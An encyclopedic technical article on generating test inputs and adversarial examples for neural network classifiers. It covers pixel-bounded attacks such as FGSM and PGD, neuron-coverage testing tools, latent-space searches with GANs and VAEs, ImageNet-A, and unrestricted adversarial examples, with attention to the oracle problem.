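# Latent-space test generation for neural networks and unrestricted adversarial examples

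## Classifiers, expected labels and small pixel changes

Latent-space test generation is a family of methods for finding inputs that a trained neural network gets wrong. A second network, a generative model, turns a list of numbers into a realistic image, and a search program varies those numbers until the network under test misclassifies the image. Software testing researchers use the technique to find faults before a system is deployed. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, who study how an attacker could cause a network to make mistakes, use much the same technique to make unrestricted adversarial examples, which are misclassified inputs that need not resemble any existing image.

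Both groups started more simply, by taking an image whose class they knew and changing its pixels too little to change that class. The class of an image made from scratch is less certain. The image may look real but show something other than what its maker intended, in which case a correct answer from the network would be marked wrong.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a colour picture is three such grids. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) write the classifier as a function that takes any grid of the right size and returns one number per class. A final step called softmax produces these numbers, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The class with the largest number is the prediction, and that number is called the confidence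 score. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until the correct class scores high on the training images, but this does not guarantee that a prediction with a score of 0.99 has a 99% chance of being right, especially on images unlike the training images.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes three datasets that recur throughout the field. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square and centred on a black background. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains 600,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Their backgrounds vary, and neighbouring digits are sometimes visible. ImageNet-1K contains about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "cat" and "pizza", at a much higher resolution.

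A classifier returns an answer for every input of the right size, even if the input is meaningless. The network multiplies and adds the brightness values it receives, and softmax then divides a total of 1 among the listed classes, which don't include "none of these". Riccio and Tonella compare this with an ordinary square-root function, which should raise an error when given a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures returns the name of an animal when given a picture of a car, rather than raising an error.

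### The oracle problem, and a "5" altered in three ways

Testers call the trained network, or the software that contains it, the system under test. Testing it requires inputs and correct answers to compare its outputs with. The source of the correct answers is called the test oracle. In a conventional test set, the oracle is the people who labelled the images, but a newly generated image has no label, which is known as the oracle problem. People can label generated images one at a time, but this is slow and expensive. Most generators instead start from a seed, an existing input with a known label, and reuse that label as the new image's expected label, on the assumption that it still applies. An output that differs from the expected label is called a misbehaviour.

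Whether a misbehaviour reveals a fault depends on the image. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it some label from the task's list. Label preservation is stricter, requiring that people still give the input the expected label. Realism is separate from both properties. In their example, a digitally altered picture of a dog may look thoroughly unreal and still be recognisable as an animal.

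Suppose the seed is a handwritten "5" that the network classifies correctly. A generator then makes three altered versions, and the network outputs "6" for each.

| Change to the "5" | Realistic | Valid | Label preserved | What the output "6" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faint grey chequered pattern over the background | No | Yes | Yes | The network has failed |
| The lower curve closed into a loop, so that people read a 6 | Yes | Yes | No | The network is right and the expected label is wrong |
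| All pixels shuffled at random | No | No | No label to preserve | There was no right answer to give |

A program that counts misbehaviours would count all three, but only the chequered "5" is a true failure, meaning a misbehaviour on an input that is valid and keeps its label. The network's output changes from 5 to 6 partway through closing the loop, and images near that point are called boundary inputs. Testers value them because they show where the network switches from one label to another, though people may well be unsure how to label the same images.

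### How a random vector becomes an image

If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image can take 256 shades of grey, there are about 10<sup>1888</sup> possible images, and almost all of them look like static. The meaningful images occupy a tiny part of this space, called the data manifold. No one can specify where the manifold lies, but a generative model learns an approximation to it from examples. The model then turns vectors of random numbers into new data resembling those examples. The space of these vectors is called the latent space.

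A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of an encoder network and a decoder network. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent coordinate. The program then draws a vector z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1), and the decoder turns z back into an image. Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original image and its copy, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distributions are from the standard normal. The second term makes it possible to generate new images because it packs the encoded images around the origin, so a vector drawn at random from the standard normal will probably lie near vectors the decoder was trained on. The encoder can also locate an existing image in the latent space.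 The images a VAE produces are usually somewhat blurry.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained with opposing objectives. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training alternates between making the discriminator's estimates more accurate and adjusting the generator to make them less accurate. GAN images tend to be sharper than those of a simple VAE, but a plain GAN has no encoder, so finding the vector for an existing photograph requires training another network or running a search. Some generators, called conditional generators, also take a class as input. The requested class can then serve as the expected label, but that label is wrong if the generator produces an image of a different class.

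A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a real image x<sub>0</sub> with random noise ε in varying proportions,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where the factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, and teaches a network to estimate ε from the mixture and t. Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise and takes out part of the estimated noise at each of many steps until an image remains. A class or a text prompt can steer every step. The starting noise is as large as the image itself, so many systems first compress images with an autoencoder, run the diffusion in the smaller space and decode the result at the end; these are latent diffusion models. A search program therefore has several things it can vary, among them the starting noise, the prompt and the intermediate states.

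A VAE trained on MNIST with a latent vector of 64 numbers shows why latent space is easier to search than pixel space. If the search tries only two values for each coordinate, there are 2<sup>784</sup> combinations in pixel space (about 10<sup>236</sup>) and 2<sup>64</sup> in latent space (about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>), which is still far too many to try. The greater advantage is that a random latent vector usually gives something like a digit, while random pixels give static. Changing one latent number may also slant the whole figure or thicken its stroke, rather than adding a dot as a change to one pixel does.

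Kang and colleagues compared pixel search with latent search on MNIST, using a VAE with 400 latent numbers. Their program altered one number at a time and kept the change if it brought the image closer to a target level of "surprise", a measure of how unlike the training images an input appears, based on the activity inside the network. Both searches did about equally well on that measure, but the pixel search produced static and the latent search produced a recognisable digit. The comparison of the images relies on looking at examples, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. The decoder also does not supply a label for the images it generates. A path through latent space from a "5" to a "6" can pass through plausible digits all the way, but the correct label changes somewhere along it.

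### Attacks within a fixed distance

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could alter a network's prediction almost at will by changing a test image too slightly for people to see. They had expected the networks to withstand such changes because "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Work over the next several years relied on this assumption as its oracle.

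In its usual form, a norm-bounded adversarial example for an image x with true label y is an image x′ that the classifier f gets wrong although it lies within a fixed small distance ε of x:

$$f(x')\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_p\leq\varepsilon .$$

The subscript p selects the norm, or way of measuring distance. The L<sub>∞</sub> norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the L<sub>2</sub> norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L<sub>0</sub> norm counts the changed pixels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this idea, starting from an image and a copy close to it in norm that the network gets wrong.

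Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to find one, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means computing a loss J, a number that is high when the output is far from the correct label, and changing the weights θ to lower it. FGSM holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

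The gradient ∇<sub>x</sub>J shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and the method moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Small changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. For a neuron with 784 weights of average size 0.1, moving each pixel by 0.1 in the unfavourable direction shifts the neuron's sum by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784, or 7.84. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a maxout network, a type of deep network, to 89.4%, and it made these errors with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of this size is visible, since black background can turn a quarter of the way to white. They defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

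Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where L is the loss, α is a small step size, 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes, and Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step has gone too far. The attack starts from a random point within the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, from which they conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better. They also trained networks on the images that PGD produced, a defence called adversarial training. Their best MNIST network then kept an accuracy above 89% against the strongest attacks they tried.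 On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. The limit in the MNIST work was 0.3 per pixel; *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the training stops working above it, where the distortion is plain to see.

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and hence the network's weights. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call this white-box access in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. With black-box access, an attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The attacker can then search for adversarial examples without gradients, or create them on a substitute network and hope they transfer to the target network. Transfer rates range from a few per cent to almost 100 per cent.

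### Neuron coverage and the first testing tools

Software testers approached the same networks with a habit from their own field. For an ordinary program they measure code coverage, the share of its lines that the tests execute, on the reasoning that a line which never runs may hide a fault. The measure is useless for a neural network, because every input runs the same lines. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, replaced it with neuron coverage. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

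$$\mathrm{NCov}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

In their worked example, a picture of a red car pushes five of a small network's eight neurons above the threshold, which gives a neuron coverage of 0.625. When they ran ten random images through each of their networks, code coverage was 100% every time, but neuron coverage never exceeded 34%. This shows that neuron coverage can distinguish between test sets, but not whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

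DeepXplore, their tool, gets its oracle by testing several networks for the same task together. It begins with a seed that all of them put in the same class c, picks one network F<sub>j</sub> at random, and changes the image by gradient ascent to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

The first term keeps the other networks confident in class c, and the second drives the chosen network away from it. The third raises the output f<sub>n</sub> of some neuron n that no test has yet activated, and the constants λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the balance between the terms. The loop stops when the networks disagree, since at least one must then be wrong, so it cannot find a mistake that all the networks share. Disagreement proves a mistake only if the image still has a correct label, so before each step the tool restricts the change to a permitted kind: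 making the whole image lighter or darker, covering it with one small rectangle, or scattering tiny black patches like dirt on a lens. From 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each of three MNIST networks and more than 1,960 for each of three ImageNet networks.

The evidence for neuron coverage as a goal was weaker. In one MNIST experiment, adding the coverage term raised coverage from 69.4% to 70.6%, lowered the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, and raised Pei and colleagues' diversity score from 237.9 to 283.3. But that score is the average distance between the new images and their seeds, so a higher score means larger changes to the images, not necessarily more varied failures. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) states that high coverage does not indicate an effective testing method.

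*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) works without the extra networks. It adapts fuzzing, which feeds a program many mutated inputs and further mutates those that reach new code. Starting from a seed image, DLFuzz follows the gradient that lowers the score of the network's original class, raises the scores of the next few classes and activates selected neurons. It keeps a mutated image for further mutation if coverage has grown and the image is still close to the seed, and it reports an error when the predicted class changes. The expected label is the network's own prediction for the seed, so if the prediction changes when the image has hardly changed, one of the two predictions must be wrong.

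The seed's label can be reused only if the image has hardly changed, and Guo and colleagues checked this. They looked through all 366 images that DLFuzz had produced, from 20 seeds per network, and found none that had become something else. They were judging their own tool, but the result is easy to believe because the changes were so small. On LeNet-1, a small MNIST network, DLFuzz's images lay 0.28 from their seeds in the L<sub>2</sub> norm, against 8.26 for DeepXplore's. Goodfellow and colleagues had described the same shortcut in adversarial training, where a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. Research on adversarial examples limited the distance from the seed, while research on neural network testing limited the distance or the kind of change. Both used closeness to the seed as the oracle for the expected label.

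### Objections to staying close

The first complaint was that the resulting images look unlike anything a deployed system would receive. Kurakin and colleagues observe that many adversarial perturbations look like high-frequency noise to people. Kang and colleagues ask what a developer should do after learning that odd pixel values in one region cause an error, since such values are unlikely to occur in practice. Riccio and Tonella suggest that they would hardly ever occur unless a camera malfunctioned, and conclude that pixel-level tools suit security testing better than ordinary functional testing.

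That would leave small changes with a secure home in security, had Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, not disputed it in the same period. They sorted attackers by what the situation allows them to submit:

- an indistinguishable change to an input that someone else has chosen;
- any change that preserves the content, as when a pirate crops the stream of a boxing match to evade a copyright filter;
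- any input that does not arouse suspicion, such as a face in a disguise good enough to pass the guards;
- any input that carries a required content, as spam and malware do;
- any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues could describe a plausible attack for every situation except the first, and in several situations attacks were already under way. They found no compelling case for the first, although well over fifty papers on defences had based their rules on it. The favourite example in those papers was a stop sign subtly altered to mislead a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. Their criticism applies to work that claims to improve security, and they grant that there are other reasons to study small perturbations. The norm-bounded definition also excludes attackers who build an unsuspicious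 input from scratch, because there is no original to measure from.

They also object that the norm poorly measures what people see. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Images at the same L<sub>2</sub> distance from an original can range from nearly identical to badly degraded. A tight limit therefore excludes many harmless changes, while a looser one allows images whose correct label is uncertain.

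Another objection, raised by Riccio and Tonella, is that a tool that only perturbs existing inputs depends on the quality of its seeds and may leave large regions of valid inputs untested. If no seed shows a 7 with a bar through its stem, adding faint speckles to the seeds will not produce one, and the tester will not learn how the network handles 7s written that way.

Without a distance limit, a search in pixel space readily produces meaningless images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixels and used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates images and keeps those with the highest confidence score for some class. In fewer than 50 generations, each run produced, for every digit, an image that an MNIST network classified with at least 99.99% confidence but no person would take for a digit. The method was less effective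 on networks trained on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of mutating individual pixels, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the classes reached 99%. A second image encoding, which favours symmetry and repetition, raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues call these images fooling images.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that fooling an MNIST classifier does not even require evolution. They fed a maxout network 10,000 samples of random noise, and it assigned 98.35% of them to some digit with a probability above one half, at an average confidence of 92.8%. It classified nearly half of these as "5" and none as "8". They could train a network to reject plain noise, but it still accepted noise adjusted by a single gradient step. When Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the MNIST training data as a separate class, evolution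 found new images that fooled the retrained network. A classifier's confidence therefore cannot keep a search among meaningful images once the search has moved away from its seed.

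## 2017: the nearest misclassified input in a GAN's latent space

A search can move far from its seed and still produce meaningful images if a generative model generates every candidate. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) used this idea to build an attack that works for both images and text. Their program finds the latent vector of an input, then looks for the nearest latent vector whose decoded output the classifier labels differently from the input. They call that output a natural adversarial example.

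Like norm-bounded attacks, the method looks for a misclassified input close to the original, but it measures distance in latent space. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with data points that lie along a curve and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. The shortest path across the boundary goes straight up and ends off the curve, where no data occurs. A latent search moves along the curve and crosses the boundary at a point that could occur in real data.

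### From an image to its latent vector

The generator comes from a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that is easier to train than the original. In place of a discriminator it has a critic C, which gives each image a score instead of a probability. The critic learns to widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated images, and the generator G learns to close it:

$$\min_G\max_C\ \mathbb E_x[C(x)]-\mathbb E_z[C(G(z))].$$

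If the critic's score cannot change too steeply between images, the widest possible gap measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images. This distance is often compared to the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another.

To find the latent vector of a given image, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network, the inverter I. Its training objective has two parts:

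$$\min_I\ \mathbb E_x\lVert G(I(x))-x\rVert+\lambda\,\mathbb E_z\big[\mathcal L(z,I(G(z)))\big].$$

The first part maps a real image into latent space and back, and penalises any difference from the original. The second starts from a random latent vector, generates an image and penalises the inverter if it fails to recover the vector. This keeps the inverter's outputs in the region of latent space on which the generator was trained. 𝓛 is the L<sub>2</sub> distance for images and the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions for text, and λ is 1 in both cases. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) compare the objective to that of CycleGAN, an image-translation system that also penalises failed round trips, but here the generator finishes training before the inverter starts.

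With both networks in place, the natural adversarial example x\* for an input x is

$$x^*=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\lVert\tilde z-I(x)\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x).$$

The condition compares the new prediction with the prediction for x, not for its reconstruction G(I(x)). A poor reconstruction could therefore change the prediction before the search begins. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the search depends on an accurate inverter, and they got better examples by fine-tuning the latent vector for each input.

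### Searching outwards

The simpler of their two algorithms, iterative stochastic search, looks for z\* in thin shells around the starting vector. For images it runs as follows:

1. Compute z′ = I(x), record the prediction f(x) and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors with lengths between r and r + 0.01, add each to z′ and decode the results.
3. Classify the 5,000 images. If all of them keep the label f(x), increase r by 0.01 and go back to step 2.
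4. Otherwise, return the image whose latent vector is closest to z′.

The search needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so it works with black-box access. However, reaching a distance of 1.61 (the average for one of the MNIST classifiers below) takes about 160 rounds and 800,000 classified images for a single seed.

Hybrid shrinking search instead starts by sampling latent vectors at all distances up to a large limit. If any change the prediction, the distance of the closest of these becomes the new limit, and the search samples the whole smaller range again. If none do, it narrows the range to its outer half. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, it checks thin shells just inside the best distance so far, working inwards, and stops after a set number of consecutive shells yield nothing closer. Zhao and colleagues found this search about four times faster, with similar results.

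Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the nearest adversarial example. The 5,000 sampled directions are sparse in a 64-dimensional space, so the search may miss a closer vector that lies between them. The distance it returns is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum.

### Digits, churches and towers

For MNIST, Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN with a 64-dimensional latent space and attacked two classifiers. One was LeNet, a small convolutional network with 98.71% test accuracy. The other was a random forest, in which five decision trees vote on the answer, with 90.45% accuracy. FGSM cannot attack the random forest because the forest has no gradient.

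The latent search altered digits in ways that resembled changes in handwriting. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a "5" made LeNet classify it as a "3". A developer can learn more from such a change than from scattered noise, though a person may also start to see a 3 as the stroke fades.

The colour images came from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs. Zhao and colleagues took 126,227 pictures each of churches and towers, reduced them to 64 pixels square and trained a classifier that reached only 71.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The search changed the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. It changed "tower" to "church" by narrowing the Eiffel Tower and turning a woman in the picture into a building.

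These changes are realistic, but a picture in which a tree has become a tower does contain a tower, so the classifier's new answer may be right. The definition requires f(x\*) to differ from f(x) but does not mention the true class of either image, and neither algorithm checks it. Even if the classifier were perfect, the search would keep widening until it reached an image of another class, then return that image as an adversarial example.

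The method treats the classifier's original prediction as the true label, but that prediction may also be wrong. At 71.3% accuracy, the classifier mislabels more than a quarter of the church and tower pictures. With only two classes, changing a wrong prediction corrects it, unless the picture's true class has changed too.

### Sentences and translations

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, and swapping them at random often ruins the grammar. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an autoencoder that turns a sentence into 300 numbers and back, and trained a generator and an inverter to map between those numbers and a 100-dimensional latent space. They trained on sentences of up to ten words from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Small moves in the latent space usually gave grammatical sentences but could change the meaning. For example, a sentence about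 a man playing an electric guitar on stage became one about a man playing with an elephant.

The corpus is for textual entailment, a task in which a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or is neutral. The search alters only the hypothesis. In one published example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", which people had labelled neutral. The search found a different alteration for each of three classifiers.

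| Classifier | Altered hypothesis | Change in prediction | Is the new prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | "The man is lost at the woods" | Contradiction to neutral | No, the old one was |
| LSTM, which reads the words in order | "The man is crying in the woods" | Neutral to contradiction | Yes |
| TreeLSTM, which follows the grammar | "The man is lost in a bed" | Neutral to contradiction | Probably not, since a man in bed is not walking among trees |

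All three sentences meet the definition, but only the LSTM's is clearly a true failure. Three examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the problem with the church pictures also occurs in text.

A translation system does not output a class, so for Google Translate, Zhao and colleagues replaced the condition on f with a "probing function", which tests whether the translation has some property. One checked for the German word "stehen" (to stand). The search satisfied it by changing a sentence about a couple sitting on the sidewalk into one about a couple who "stand on the bench". Google translated the new sentence correctly, and Zhao and colleagues accept that examples like this do not expose a weakness.

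Another probing function searched for English sentences with two verbs whose German translation had only one. It found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation had people sitting in a "Wohnzimmeressen", roughly a living-room meal, and left out the verb for eating. This test is a partial oracle that compares the output with the new input rather than with the old output, so it still works when the new sentence differs in meaning from the original.

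### Latent distance as a measure of robustness

Zhao and colleagues also used the distance between z\* and z′ to compare classifiers. They count a classifier as more robust if its prediction changes only after a large move in latent space. They ran the hybrid search on 100 MNIST digits and 1,260 test sentences.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average latent distance | Share of inputs where its distance was the largest |
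|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Entailment | Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

In both tasks, ranking the classifiers by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. They then trained 80 MNIST classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularisation and amount of training data, and again found a strong correlation between distance and accuracy. They concluded that latent distance could be used to evaluate a classifier without labelled data.

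The correlation between latent distance and accuracy is useful, but it holds only among classifiers that have learned the task reasonably well. Latent distance measures how stable a prediction is, and a poor classifier can be very stable. For example, a program that answers "5" to every image is about 10% accurate on MNIST, but no move in latent space will change its answer.

A small study with human judges supported the ranking. For 20 digits, judges compared an adversarial example made against the random forest with one made against LeNet, with 13 responses per question. They chose the random forest's image as closer to the original 87% of the time. They said that 88% of the random forest's images looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet, the more accurate classifier. In a separate comparison on LeNet, they found the latent search's changes more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time.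 For text, with four responses per question, judges rated 86% of the sentences made against the LSTM as grammatical and 81% as similar to the original. For the TreeLSTM, the figures were 78% and 58%.

The study measured naturalness and similarity but not whether the altered inputs kept their labels, because it did not ask the judges which digit they saw or whether the altered sentence still had its original relation to the premise. Even naturalness is hard to measure directly, as Li, Li and colleagues (2018) remark in *Security Matters*, and they too judge the method by its sample outputs.

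Zhao and colleagues address the gap near the end of their paper. They describe an "implicit assumption" that small latent changes preserve the class, and concede that large ones can produce samples that look like another class. They reply that FGSM has the same weakness when ε is large, and that the ranking still holds because the affected classifiers are the ones that needed the largest changes. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it does not help a tester who wants to know which images show a fault.

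### Searching by gradient

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021) developed latent distance into a set of metrics in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, first released in March 2020. They assume a separate generator for each class, which maps latent vectors to images. Changing the latent vector of a "5" therefore gives another image from the generator for 5s, and that generator determines the expected label. This is a better reason to trust the label than closeness alone, but the label is still unreliable if the generator produces a bad 5.

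The simplest metrics involve no attack. Latent generation accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on generated images, and latent reconstruction accuracy is its accuracy on real images that have been mapped into the latent space and back. Another metric involves adding random noise to the latent vector. Ordinary noise would spread the vectors more widely than those the generator trained on, so Buzhinsky and colleagues use noise that preserves the latent distribution and keeps the images plausible even when the noise is large.

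The remaining metrics concern the worst case and adapt two existing measures from pixel space. Adversarial severity is the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, which is similar to what Zhao and colleagues computed. Adversarial frequency measures how the classifier performs on the worst inputs within a set limit on the change. In latent space, the limit depends on how likely the noise is.

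They find the worst case by running PGD on the latent vector. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the latent vector. This requires white-box access, but the gradient gives the search a direction, so it doesn't need thousands of random guesses. The method also works with generative autoencoders.

In four image classification case studies, they compared conventionally trained classifiers with ones trained to resist norm-bounded attacks. Classifiers with higher accuracy on ordinary images tended to be more robust in latent space, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues. Robustness to pixel changes was not similarly associated with latent-space robustness, so a defence against small perturbations does not seem to carry over to changes in shape or style. For the classifiers with this defence, however, the smallest latent changes that caused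 a misclassification produced images that were further from the original, both in pixels and to the eye.

The gradient search also found changes that were often visually small, and smaller than those Zhao and colleagues had reported. Some of the changes in the 2017 images may therefore have been large because the search missed closer examples, not because the classifiers were robust to smaller changes. Smaller changes are also less likely to alter an image's true class.

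### Photographs with the same name

The term "natural adversarial example" soon acquired a second meaning. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to real, unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) describes the "perturbation" in such images as already existing in the natural setting. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) had earlier used "natural adversarial image" more narrowly, for a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct.

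Hendrycks and colleagues collected 7,500 such photographs in 200 ImageNet classes to make the dataset ImageNet-A. They downloaded pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, using user-supplied labels and tags. They then ran ten crops of each picture through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, and removed the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. The team limited how often the same misclassification could appear, and graduate students chose clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 reached the shortlist and 80 entered the dataset.

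DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Because the filter had removed the easy pictures, the 2% does not estimate how often a network fails in use. Most of the errors are true failures, though, because people had checked the labels. The checking took graduate students several months, and the method can only find failures on photographs that already exist.

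Both meanings remain in use. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how well networks handle unfamiliar data, lists ImageNet-A among its benchmarks as "naturally adversarial examples". Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, use the term for images that a generative editor has altered according to a written description.

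## 2018: unrestricted adversarial examples generated from scratch

Zhao and colleagues' search had to start from an existing input and treated the classifier's prediction for that input as the true label. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did neither. They used a generator to produce images of a chosen class, searched its latent space for one that the classifier under attack gets wrong, and paid people to say what the image shows.

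The motivating case is a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing roadside sign, while a less restricted attacker can manufacture a new one with a different font or a smaller size. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels a sign that people still recognize as a stop sign.

### The two definitions

Both definitions rely on an oracle o, which gives the correct class of every image in its domain 𝒪. Song and colleagues take the oracle to be human judgement and 𝒪 to be the images that look realistic to people, so static has no correct class. The classifier f, by contrast, gives a class for every image. If 𝒯 is a set of test images and ε a small distance, the perturbation-based (norm-bounded) adversarial examples are

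$$\mathcal A_p=\{x\in\mathcal O\mid\exists x'\in\mathcal T:\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\leq\varepsilon\ \text{and}\ f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\},$$

and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal A_u=\{x\in\mathcal O\mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

The first definition covers an image x in 𝒪 if the classifier gets it wrong and some test image x′ within ε of x has the same true class and is classified correctly. The second definition covers every image in 𝒪 that the classifier gets wrong, so every image in 𝒜<sub>p</sub> is also in 𝒜<sub>u</sub>. Some images belong only to 𝒜<sub>u</sub>. For example, if no test image shows a 7 with a bar through its stem, a misclassified 7 of that kind has no test image within ε. The misclassified photographs in ImageNet-A also belong to 𝒜<sub>u</sub>, although nobody altered them.

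Earlier attacks used the condition o(x′) = o(x) in the first definition as their oracle, assuming that x had the same label as its neighbour x′. An example generated from scratch has no such neighbour, so o(x) has to be determined another way.

An unrestricted adversarial example is nearly the same as a true failure, except that its definition does not include an expected label. Suppose a generator is meant to produce a 5 but produces a clear 6, and the classifier labels it 3. The image is in 𝒜<sub>u</sub> because people and the classifier disagree, even though the generator also made a mistake. In their experiments, Song and colleagues use a stricter test than their definition and count an image as a success only if people see the requested class.

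Later authors have drawn the boundary in other places:

- Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, admit any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not.
- Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, reserve "unrestricted" for images whose latent vector lies close to a starting vector that the classifier handles correctly. They state that this narrower set still contains every norm-bounded example, but that does not follow, since a photograph with added noise may be an image that the generator cannot produce.
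- Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, require an original image that the classifier gets right, and an altered version that people rate as no more modified than real images, within a set tolerance. Their definition leaves out images made from scratch.

A success rate for "unrestricted" attacks can therefore refer to quite different sets of images.

### A generator that takes a class as input

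Song and colleagues needed a generator g(z, y) that turns a random vector z and a class y into an image of that class. They chose the auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, which Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) introduced in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*. Its discriminator has two outputs: the probability that an image is real, and a probability for each class. Training uses two quantities,

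$$L_S=\mathbb E[\log P(\text{real}\mid X_{\text{real}})]+\mathbb E[\log P(\text{fake}\mid X_{\text{fake}})],$$

$$L_C=\mathbb E[\log P(c\mid X_{\text{real}})]+\mathbb E[\log P(c\mid X_{\text{fake}})],$$

where c is the class of the real image or the class requested of the generator. Training the discriminator increases L<sub>S</sub> + L<sub>C</sub>, and training the generator increases L<sub>C</sub> − L<sub>S</sub>. The two networks thus have opposite goals on realism and the same goal on class.

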